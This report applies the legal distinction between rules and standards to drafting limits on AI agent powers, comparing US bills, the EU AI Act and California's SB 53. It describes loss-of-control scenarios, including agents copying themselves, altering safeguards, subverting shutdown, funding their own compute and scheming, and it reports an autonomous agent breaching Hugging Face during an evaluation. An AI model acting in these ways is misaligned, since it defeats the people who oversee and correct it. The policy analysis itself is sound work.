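# Rules versus standards in drafting legal limits on AI agent powers

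## What are rules and standards, and which agent powers would the law limit?

Lawmakers can write a legal command as a rule or as a standard. They set most of a rule's content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 100 km/h. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets most of its content later, when a court or regulator applies it to a particular drive. Lawmakers face this choice in traffic law, pollution control and tax, and would face it again in limiting what AI agents can do. They can forbid named acts, such as an agent copying itself, or they can require the people behind an agent to keep it under human control and let courts and regulators decide case by case what that takes.

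### AI agents and three of their powers

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that can act independently in pursuit of complex goals, with only limited human oversight. An agent works in a loop, in which it gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Software around the AI model keeps the loop running, so nobody has to approve each step.

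According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), agentic AI still had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025, and the drafters of Singapore's framework for such systems conceded that there was no consensus on what an agent is. Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures it by how far the designers intended the agent to act without its user. At the highest level, the user only observes.

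Autonomy in this sense is compatible with control. Someone can leave an agent to sort invoices overnight and still be able to stop it in the morning and undo its mistakes. The danger is uncontrolled autonomy, in which an agent acts where the people responsible for it cannot effectively direct, correct or stop it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a global assessment by researchers and policy advisers, discusses this as loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises that as the hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and adds that regaining control can be expensive. Greater autonomy does tend to weaken control. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," said Yoshua Bengio, one of the report's chairs, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the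 Limits of Oversight*.

Three powers matter here because each could let a system persist without the people responsible for it.

Replication means an agent creating another running copy of itself. Switching off one machine does not stop a copy running on another, and the agent's owners may not know where that copy is.

Self-modification means an agent changing its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), code, objectives or safeguards. The developer then knows less about the agent, because earlier tests were run on a different version. In the worst case, the change disables the mechanism for stopping the agent.

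Self-funding means that an agent obtains money or computing power and uses it for its own operation. A program on rented computers normally stops running when somebody stops paying the bill. If the agent pays the bill itself, its owners can no longer shut it down by not paying.

This argument is about people losing control, and it does not depend on any of the three acts doing damage by itself. People could also lose control in other ways. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report points to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. An agent could do both without copying, altering or funding itself.

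### When the law gets its content

Scholars distinguish rules from standards in different ways. The clearest distinction comes from the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, whose *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) bases it solely on whether the law's content is set before people act (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*).

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, compares the American speed limit of 65 miles per hour with a law requiring people to drive "no faster than is reasonable". With the speed limit, the legislature has already decided how fast is too fast, so a court only needs to know how fast the car was going. Under the second law, the court does some of the lawmaking itself. It has to find out about the fog, the traffic and the state of the road, and then decide what speed would have been reasonable in those conditions.

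An example in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is closer to the problem of agents. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a later proceeding to decide which substances are hazardous, after a company has released something. Whether the law's content is settled before or after the release also determines who pays to work it out, and Kaplow based an economic theory of the choice between rules and standards on that point.

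Real laws fall between pure rules and pure standards. Korobkin describes a spectrum and shows how a law can move along it in either direction. Suppose courts occasionally excuse a driver who broke the speed limit to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital. The limit is still a rule, but no longer a pure one. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, drivers are in effect subject to a standard, despite the posted limit. A standard can also become more like a rule. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and one court finds an unheated apartment uninhabitable. Once later courts treat that decision as settling the matter for every unheated apartment, part of the standard has become a rule.

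The wording of a law doesn't always show whether it is a rule or a standard, because that depends on how much a person can find out before acting. Kaplow imagines a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" where everyone knows that judges will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. The ban is worded as a standard, but Kaplow counts it as essentially a rule because a company can look up the answer beforehand.

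### Precision is a separate question

Kaplow thinks it is a mistake to equate rules with simplicity and standards with subtlety, and he seems right. He uses "precision" to mean how finely a law distinguishes one kind of conduct from another. An environmental regulation becomes more precise as it separates more pollutants. A law's precision is independent of when its details are decided.

A single speed limit for every road in a country would be a crude rule. Different limits for motorways, school streets, heavy lorries and wet weather would make a detailed rule, which a driver could still read before setting out. Tax codes are even more detailed. Kaplow compares them with asking a jury the open question of how much tax somebody ought to pay, which the jury would surely answer by considering far fewer factors.

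Standards can be crude too. Kaplow points out that in an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties will not commission many expert studies and the judge will not spend weeks on the case, even though a court applying "reasonable care" may in theory consider everything relevant. And when a court does draw fine distinctions, they influence conduct only if people could have predicted them.

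A drafter of AI law therefore has to choose between a rule and a standard, and also decide how complex to make it. A ban on replication would be a rule whether it was one sentence long or ran to ten pages with separate provisions for backups, laboratory tests and commercial services. A duty to keep agents under control, which is a standard, could likewise require a brief hearing on two or three facts or a month of expert testimony.

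### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The standard example of how rules go wrong is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced it in 1958, and Lon Fuller of Harvard attacked it the same year. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) suggests that one might reasonably assume the ban is meant to keep people in the park safe.

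A law is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that does not threaten what the law is meant to protect. Read literally, the sign keeps out a parked ambulance waiting for a casualty and Fuller's counterexample, a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. A law is under-inclusive when it permits conduct that does threaten what it is meant to protect. For example, the sign allows a horse at full gallop, which endangers toddlers, because a horse is not a vehicle.

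Both errors come from how rules work. Struchiner and his co-authors explain that legal rules usually forbid a type of act because acts of that type tend to cause some harm, but the tendency is never perfect. Some people would drive home safely after drinking, and some sober drivers are dangerous. Lawmakers accept the mismatch because checking the type of act is easier and provokes less argument than predicting each act's consequences. Checking the type of act may also give better results on average if the forecasters are biased or make large errors.

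Vagueness is a different problem from poor fit, as the park example shows. Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as a bicycle or roller skates. A better definition can shrink the penumbra without improving the fit. Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, observed, tongue in cheek, that American federal law defines "vehicle" as any contrivance that people use or could use for transportation on land. That definition would remove the doubts about skateboards, but it would also ban prams and wheelchairs from the park.

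Disputes over wheelchairs have arisen in practice. ADA Chronicles recounts how rangers in American national parks applied a general ban on vehicles on paths, while in wilderness areas the working principle was "no wheeled devices". Because wheelchairs have wheels, disputes followed about where their users could go. Courts have also dealt with the opposite situation, in which an object fell outside a rule. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from a 1931 United States Supreme Court case about whether a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines covered an aeroplane. The Court held that it did not, so the statute did not apply to a man who had been convicted of transporting a stolen plane from Illinois to Oklahoma.

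Fuller would have said that sensible readers avoid such results by asking what the rule is for. Struchiner and his colleagues ran four studies to test how far people actually do this. In the first, 272 volunteers, most without legal training, considered a restaurant that had banned dogs so that they would not bother the customers. The test cases included a stuffed dog, a quiet dog that passed for a toy and a dog in a realistic pig costume. Across the studies, people considered both a rule's text and its purpose but gave more weight to the text, and they favoured it even more in conditions that encouraged analytic thinking. This is only indirect evidence about judges, but someone who drafts an over-broad ban should probably not rely on its readers to narrow it.

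Standards can also be over-inclusive or under-inclusive when applied. In theory, a court can avoid these errors by considering the law's purpose in each case, but Korobkin warns that adjudicators make mistakes, limit their effort and sometimes pursue their own agendas. Reading the statute would not reveal the resulting errors in advance.

### Two clauses for comparison

The following clauses are illustrations written for this report. A real statute would add definitions and exceptions.

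> Draft A: No one may develop or operate an agent that creates a running copy of itself, changes its own weights or code, or obtains money or computing power and spends it on its own operation.

> Draft B: Developers and operators must take reasonable care to prevent an agent from operating outside effective human control.

The developer is whoever builds or trains the system, and the operator is whoever runs it or puts it to use. Draft A is an enumerated ban, which lists the forbidden acts. Draft B is an outcome duty, which describes a result to prevent and lets the person bound by it choose how to prevent it.

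Draft A is near the rule end of the spectrum, but it isn't a pure rule because a phrase like "running copy" has borderline cases. It also covers less than the powers it is meant to limit. Self-modification includes changes to an agent's objectives and safeguards, but Draft A mentions only weights and code. Draft B is near the standard end. It resembles the duty in negligence law to act as a reasonable person would, which Korobkin calls close to a pure standard because no particular fact automatically establishes a breach or rules one out.

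Lists are often written as rules and outcome duties as standards, but they do not have to be. A legislature could make an outcome duty much more like a rule by requiring, for example, that an operator be able to halt every running copy of an agent within one minute. Draft A and Draft B therefore differ both in what they specify (a list or an outcome) and in whether they use a rule or a standard, and it will sometimes matter which difference produces a given effect.

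Both drafts impose duties on people and companies rather than on the agent. This follows existing practice in the European Union's AI Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as dividing its obligations among model providers, system providers and the deployers who use the systems. If an agent copies itself in breach of Draft A, the defendant is whoever developed or operated the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the contrast. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month, choosing stock and setting prices to try to make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. Draft A would not apply, because the agent spent the money on stock. If it had used the takings to rent servers for itself, that would have been self-funding and would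 have breached Draft A, even if the business had done well and everyone at Anthropic had approved. Under Draft B, the question would be whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care to remain able to direct, correct and stop the agent. The losses alone would not settle that, because an agent that runs a business badly may still be easy to control.

This report compares the drafts on four tests. Fit is how closely the conduct a draft forbids matches the conduct that really threatens human control, so it covers both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Clarity in advance is how reliably a developer can tell, before building or releasing an agent, whether the law allows it. Enforceability depends on what an official would have to prove and whether the official could act before the harm was done. Resistance to evasion is how hard it is to obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. In Korobkin's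 example of evasion, a town bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, and a reveller sets his stereo to 99 and puts it by an open window, six inches from a neighbour trying to sleep.

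## How are limits on AI agents being drafted now?

Most current proposals mix rules and standards, usually with a rule to decide which companies the law binds and a standard to describe the danger. For example, a company can work out whether it used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, but somebody else may later decide whether that model is "evading control". Only a few texts list an agent's acts one by one, as Draft A does. None of the American bills appears to ban self-funding, based on their wording and published accounts of them.

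### Where the texts stand

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Several bills were in committee. Any that do not pass before Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people across most fields and pause work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reported that the bill was still in committee in November.

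The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. It would require large providers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended.

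The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about their risks and report safety incidents. The biggest companies would also need an outside body to verify their precautions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the bill's lead sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The introduced version would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, but on 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text for that version had been released.

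The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced AI systems to federal testing. Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Two further American proposals are known mainly from the press. Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) described it at the end of September in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, without having seen the bill. Khanna had shared only a summary with CNBC. The AI company Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. In Britain, a bill seeks to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in September in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

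The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. Other limits appear in non-binding declarations. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing (IDAIS-Beijing) signed a statement opposing AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits for AI.

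### Sorting the wording

Most bills contain both rules and standards. The table separates the elements that a company could mostly settle in advance from those that someone must judge case by case.

| Text | Closer to a rule | Closer to a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (in committee) | Pause on AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Ban on AI that surpasses people across most fields or could disempower humanity |
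| Human Control Over AI Act (planned in September 2026) | Ban on models changing their own shutdown controls | Ban on "recursive" self-improvement and on changes to "core" objectives |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | $100 million training cost, $500 million revenue, reports within 15 days | "Loss-of-control scenario", proportionate emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | More than 10²⁶ operations, tiers based on revenue and spending | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, "evading control" |
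| Anthropic's draft (not introduced as of mid-October 2026) | Need for a judge's approval before the government blocks a model | "Imminent risk" of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage |
| S. 2938 (referred to committee) | No deployment without joining the testing programme | Federal assessment of loss of control and scheming |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Presumption of high capability above 10²⁵ operations | Duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risk" |
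| California's SB 53 (in force) | Figures of 50 people and $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk", evading control |
| IDAIS-Beijing statement (no legal force) | No copying or improvement without human approval | What counts as improvement |

The sorting is rough. A judge could find hard cases under any entry in the middle column, and an agency could later write regulations that settle much of the right-hand column. The figures for deaths and damage are the hardest to classify because they are precise numbers within a test that depends on prediction.

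### Which developers the definitions reach

A law applies only to companies that meet its definitions, and several of these texts begin theirs with training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers like this measure because it is easy to quantify and verify. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply.

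According to the same paper, a weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk it creates. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold may miss more and more of the models that worried lawmakers.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary widely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use 10²⁵ operations to decide which systems fall under its pause. According to The Standard, the pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning those systems, and from deploying unreleased ones. The proposed secretary would adjust the figure every year. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category. Its provider then has extra duties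 but may continue training.

Europe's threshold also constrains regulators less. The European Commission can place a model in the category even if its training used fewer operations, based on criteria such as training data, benchmark results and number of users. It can amend the threshold too. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable way to include a model below its threshold, which is ten times higher at 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be excluded however capable it was.

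Changing "or" to "and" in a threshold can reverse the error it risks, from covering too many models to covering too few. California's SB 1047 changed in this way before the governor vetoed it in 2024. An early version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* with enough compute to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the early version guarded against missing capable models that used little compute, while the final version guarded against covering models that used a lot of compute but were cheap to train.

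Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act drops the operation count and keeps the cost test. It would apply to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing American price of cloud computing, as the Secretary determines it. If cloud prices halve, a training run that costs $150 million today would cost $75 million, and the system could fall outside the law. SB 1047 avoided this by fixing the price at the start of training, but Lieu's bill does not give a date for the calculation. It does require the Secretary to update its definitions every year, which offers a chance to fix the problem.

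The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Yet the bill also directs this official to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, it would make sense to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

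Money provides another filter. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). To be a "frontier developer" under that draft, a company had to have earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year as well as having trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large" one had to have earned more than $500 million. The July bill removes the revenue test from the lowest tier and adds spending tests to the higher tiers:

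- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, over the same period.

A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI development over three years would not have counted as a frontier developer under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would count as a large frontier developer if it had trained a model above the compute threshold. That seems an improvement, since what a laboratory can build depends more on its spending than on its revenue.

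The AI Kill Switch Act still bases coverage on sales. It would apply only to a company that offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this exempts a newly released system, which earned nothing the year before, although a regulator might read "technology" to mean a whole product line. An agent that a company keeps for its own staff would also fall outside the definition. The bill also excludes events in structured testing from its definition of a reportable incident, which is relevant to the Hugging Face breach because it began inside an OpenAI evaluation.

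These thresholds measure the size of a model or a business, not how freely an agent acts. The Kill Switch Act defines an AI system to include software that operates autonomously by using AI, which would cover the software that keeps an agent running, but the cost test still applies. Draft A and Draft B have no thresholds. Draft A would apply to a student whose agent starts a second copy of itself on a laptop, and Draft B would require the same student to take reasonable care to keep the agent under control. Lawmakers who don't want to regulate the student would have to add a threshold or an exemption, and then answer the same questions about compute and money.

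### Limits on what an agent does

The IDAIS-Beijing statement is an early enumerated list that resembles Draft A. However, the scientists opposed copying and improvement *without human approval*, while Draft A forbids replication even with approval. An approval condition allows useful copying, but someone must then decide who may approve it and whether one approval can authorise a thousand copies.

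Khanna's bill is the current American proposal most similar to Draft A. As Stan describes it, the bill would forbid recursive self-improvement by AI models. It would also forbid a model to alter its "core" objectives, or the controls that contain it or shut it down, unless a person makes the change. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity, so in practice it would lead to a licensing system. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

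Khanna's list only partly overlaps with Draft A. It focuses on changes to a model's objectives and controls, which Draft A does not mention, and covers other changes only if the model is improving itself recursively, meaning that one improvement helps produce the next. If a model rewrote one line of its own code to fix a spelling mistake, Draft A would apply, but Khanna's ban probably would not unless the line affected the model's controls.

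The ban Khanna has described is a list, but some of its items contain standards, so it also leaves room for argument. A company could dispute which objectives are "core", or whether a model changed its controls on its own if an engineer had approved a batch of proposed edits without reading them. The eventual bill text might settle both points.

The AI Kill Switch Act also names acts, but it does not forbid them. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists four:

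- disobeying the developer or operator in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure
- altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights

Two of these scenarios come close to the powers discussed in this report. Altering safety restrictions is a form of self-modification, and an agent needs access to the weights before it can copy itself in full, though the bill does not mention copying. If any of the scenarios occurs, the company must report it within 15 days, and the Secretary may order proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company breaks the law if it lacks the required shutdown capability, fails to report or disobeys an order, but not merely because a scenario occurred. Penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the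 emergency provisions.

The four acts are examples of a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines more broadly as a system pursuing, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition might cover a customer-service agent that has learned to end calls quickly instead of resolving complaints. Lieu presumably didn't have that agent in mind, and the Secretary would be unlikely to shut it down. But its provider might still be unsure whether to file a report, and the bill's relief for trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days would not remove that uncertainty.

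Elsewhere, self-replication is a subject of study or concern but is not itself banned. S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to analyse what the tests had found about self-replication, scheming (deceiving the people who design or operate a system) and automated AI development. The bill would ban deployment by developers who refuse to take part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban a system for being able to replicate. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act mentions self-replication among the possible systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret European legislation but do not create prohibitions, so a European provider would not break the Act merely because its model copied itself.

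Self-funding is missing from these lists. The nearest American provision is the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model committing theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight. An agent that stole money to rent servers would meet that definition only if there was a foreseeable risk that the incident would contribute to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. An agent that paid for its servers with money it earned honestly would not be committing theft. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, such earnings could at most help show that the agent was pursuing a goal nobody intended.

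### Limits on what an AI system could do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development and forbid certain capabilities. Its drafters have given different descriptions of the ban, and these would make different systems legal.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Reports of the introduced bill follow the stricter wording. The Standard, for example, describes AI that "surpasses" human cognitive abilities across most fields.

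Suppose a system is as good as a competent professional at law, accounting, programming and medicine, but worse than most people at everything else. It might well be illegal under the summary, because it matches human performance and four professions could count as a broad range. It would be legal under the reported wording of the introduced bill, as long as it had no other forbidden capability, because it doesn't surpass people across most fields. Both versions leave open which humans to use for comparison, which matters because a system can beat the average adult at chess or translation and still lose to a specialist.

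President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used nearly the same phrase about easy modification. It covered models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing serious security risks. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, one of the order's examples was the ability to evade human control through deception or obfuscation. This gave federal officials a capability definition that directly addressed control, but its immediate effect was a duty to report, and a simple compute threshold applied in its place until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed criteria.

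The proposed ban's second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it does not depend on comparing AI with people. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar also included overthrowing or undermining the United States government. According to The Standard, the introduced bill extends the test to systems that could take actions capable of destroying humanity.

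Both tests concern what a system could do, so a developer could break the law with an AI that had always obeyed its operators. Draft B, by contrast, would allow an extremely capable agent if its developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it from escaping effective control. Sanders and Casar appear to doubt that anyone could control AI at that level, and if they are right, banning the capability is safer. The difference in wording therefore reflects a disagreement about whether people can control superintelligent AI.

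The bill would also cover dangerous abilities that fall short of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release and summary from September both gave subverting shutdown commands as an example. The press release included this ability in the ban, but under the summary, the new agency would supervise its removal. Tom's Guide reports that the introduced bill would restrict certain systems with such abilities, and that the new department could order them taken off the internet, modified or disabled. Some people who recklessly break the law could face 20 years in prison, so a developer would want to know which systems the law covers before training one.

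S. 2938 takes a more cautious approach to superintelligence by directing the Department of Energy to study the possibility and propose ways to prevent or manage it. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the definition of artificial superintelligence refers to AI that can operate autonomously for long periods. That feature is closer to agency than a comparison with human test scores would be.

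### Limits that depend on a danger

California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all use roughly the same threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The test in California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, is whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to harm on that scale. One way the harm can arise is if a model evades the control of its developer or user.

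Although these definitions contain figures, they work less like rules when officials apply them before a disaster. An official must then estimate how likely a model is to contribute to such a disaster, and two competent experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. After a disaster, an official can count the dead and add up the damage. The AI Kill Switch Act uses lower figures, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, for one type of reportable incident. Those figures work as a rule because the harm must already have happened, although the Secretary would still have to establish that the system's unintended conduct caused it.

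Under the FRONTIER Act, evading control is not enough by itself to create a catastrophic risk. For example, an agent could escape its developer and run on rented servers, sorting public weather data. If the developer cannot stop it, this is uncontrolled autonomy in the sense used here, but it is a catastrophic risk under the bill only if the escape creates a foreseeable and material risk of the large harm. The bill partly closes this gap by requiring developers to report "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is in danger, but it does not define the term.

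Leaving terms undefined may cause trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal AI framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It also cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks which, four years after Congress passed it, still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. This is a serious objection to requiring reports before explaining what to report. It is weaker against a general duty of care, because courts have long applied such duties without a standard measurement of care.

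The FRONTIER Act has a still more open test for the largest companies. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would have to assess whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The organisation would have to weigh, for example, a possible cancer treatment against a small chance of an escaped agent causing mass deaths. Few developers could predict the result from the statute alone.

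Some of that uncertainty could shrink before an assessment. To obtain a licence, a verification organisation must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods. Large developers must also publish and comply with a safety framework that includes their own risk thresholds. If a company stated in its framework that it would not release a model able to copy itself onto outside servers, that commitment would become a rule, and breaking it could cost the company up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill could therefore impose quite different rules on rival laboratories, since each would write its own.

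The EU AI Act creates a similar arrangement in a different way. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. This duty is a standard that specifies an outcome. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the duty and treats loss of control as one of the systemic risks to address. Neither the duty nor the code requires every provider to prevent replication in the same way.

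The American proposals also differ on who may apply the standard in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could also issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and the developer could challenge either order afterwards. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reported. In both versions, the phrase "imminent risk" leaves most of the decision until a case arises, so a developer would have to predict how a cabinet secretary would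 rule under the FRONTIER Act, or how a judge would rule under Anthropic's draft.

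## When is a precise rule worth its cost?

A precise rule is worth its cost when many people face much the same question and the answer stays right long enough for them to use it. Some questions about running AI agents seem to fit this description. For example, thousands of companies might want to know whether an agent may start a second copy of itself when it gets busy. The disasters that worry lawmakers are different because they will probably be rare, each may take a form nobody has seen before, and a single one could cost more than all those companies spend on legal advice.

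### Kaplow's cost argument

Lawmakers decide once what a rule requires. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to predict what it requires, and a court or regulator has to decide case by case. Kaplow therefore expects rules to cost more to create, and standards to cost more to interpret and apply.

Most of the work of making a rule is research. As Korobkin points out, lawmakers who set a speed limit must think about someone driving at 75 miles per hour on a dry day, someone driving at the same speed in bad weather, and so on through the likely situations. Draft A was quick to write because it skips that stage and makes no provision for backups or laboratory tests, so it isn't a counterexample to Kaplow's claim that rules take more work to write than standards. A ban like this saves work at first by leaving its mistakes to be dealt with later.

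The research behind a precise rule is more worthwhile when the same dispute comes up often. Lawmakers do that research once, while adjudicators applying a standard have to keep working out the same result from the same facts, which Korobkin compares to reinventing the wheel. If disputes are rare, lawmakers may research questions that never come up. Rules are also less practical when cases differ in many ways, because lawmakers might need dozens of them to reach the results that a court could reach with one standard.

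Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. As Posner restates the reasoning in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, a person buys legal advice only if it lowers their expected costs by more than its price. Suppose advice would save a small company $40,000 in expected penalties and wasted precautions. The company will pay a lawyer $10,000 to look up a rule, but it won't pay $100,000 for an opinion on how a court might read a standard, so it guesses what the standard requires. Only the rule changes what the company does, even if a court would later apply the standard perfectly. Posner adds that some people will learn the law in either form, some only if it is a rule, and some not at all. The better form then depends partly on how many people are in each group.

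A standard can be easier to learn than a complicated rule. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near people's homes. If the law permits whatever is "reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. But if what is reasonable depends only on what other manufacturers do, finding that out could be easier than reading a complicated rule. Operators of AI agents probably can't rely on common practice yet, because practices for controlling agents have had so little time to form.

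### A worked example

A simple formula brings these costs together:

> Total cost = P + n·c + E

P is the cost of writing the law, including research. The number of compliance decisions is n, and c is the cost of learning what the law requires for each one. E is the loss from wrong results, including harm the law fails to prevent and useful activity it wrongly stops. The formula assumes that courts and regulators spend the same amount applying a rule as they do a standard. This assumption favors standards, since Kaplow expects them to cost more to apply.

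In an invented example, a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per decision to learn, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per decision to learn. If E is the same for both, the rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $90,000 per decision, so the two break even at 100 decisions.

Now suppose technology has changed and the rule no longer fits. Each decision under it causes an extra $50,000 of error, perhaps because companies give up useful products or install a safeguard that no longer works. The rule now saves only $40,000 per decision, and the break-even point rises to 225 decisions.

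| Compliance decisions | Rule | Standard | Outdated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.2 million | $3 million | $11.2 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $11 million | $16 million |
| 225 | $12.25 million | $23.5 million | $23.5 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $101 million | $70 million |

Even an outdated rule can cost less than a standard if enough people use it. But once the cost of its errors reaches $90,000 per decision, the rule no longer saves money on each decision, so it never recovers its higher upfront cost.

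The example also treats c as fixed, although court decisions can lower it. Suppose that after 50 decisions the courts have clarified the standard so well that learning it costs $10,000, the same as learning the rule. By then the standard has cost $6 million and the rule $10.5 million. From then on, both totals rise at the same rate, so the standard stays cheaper.

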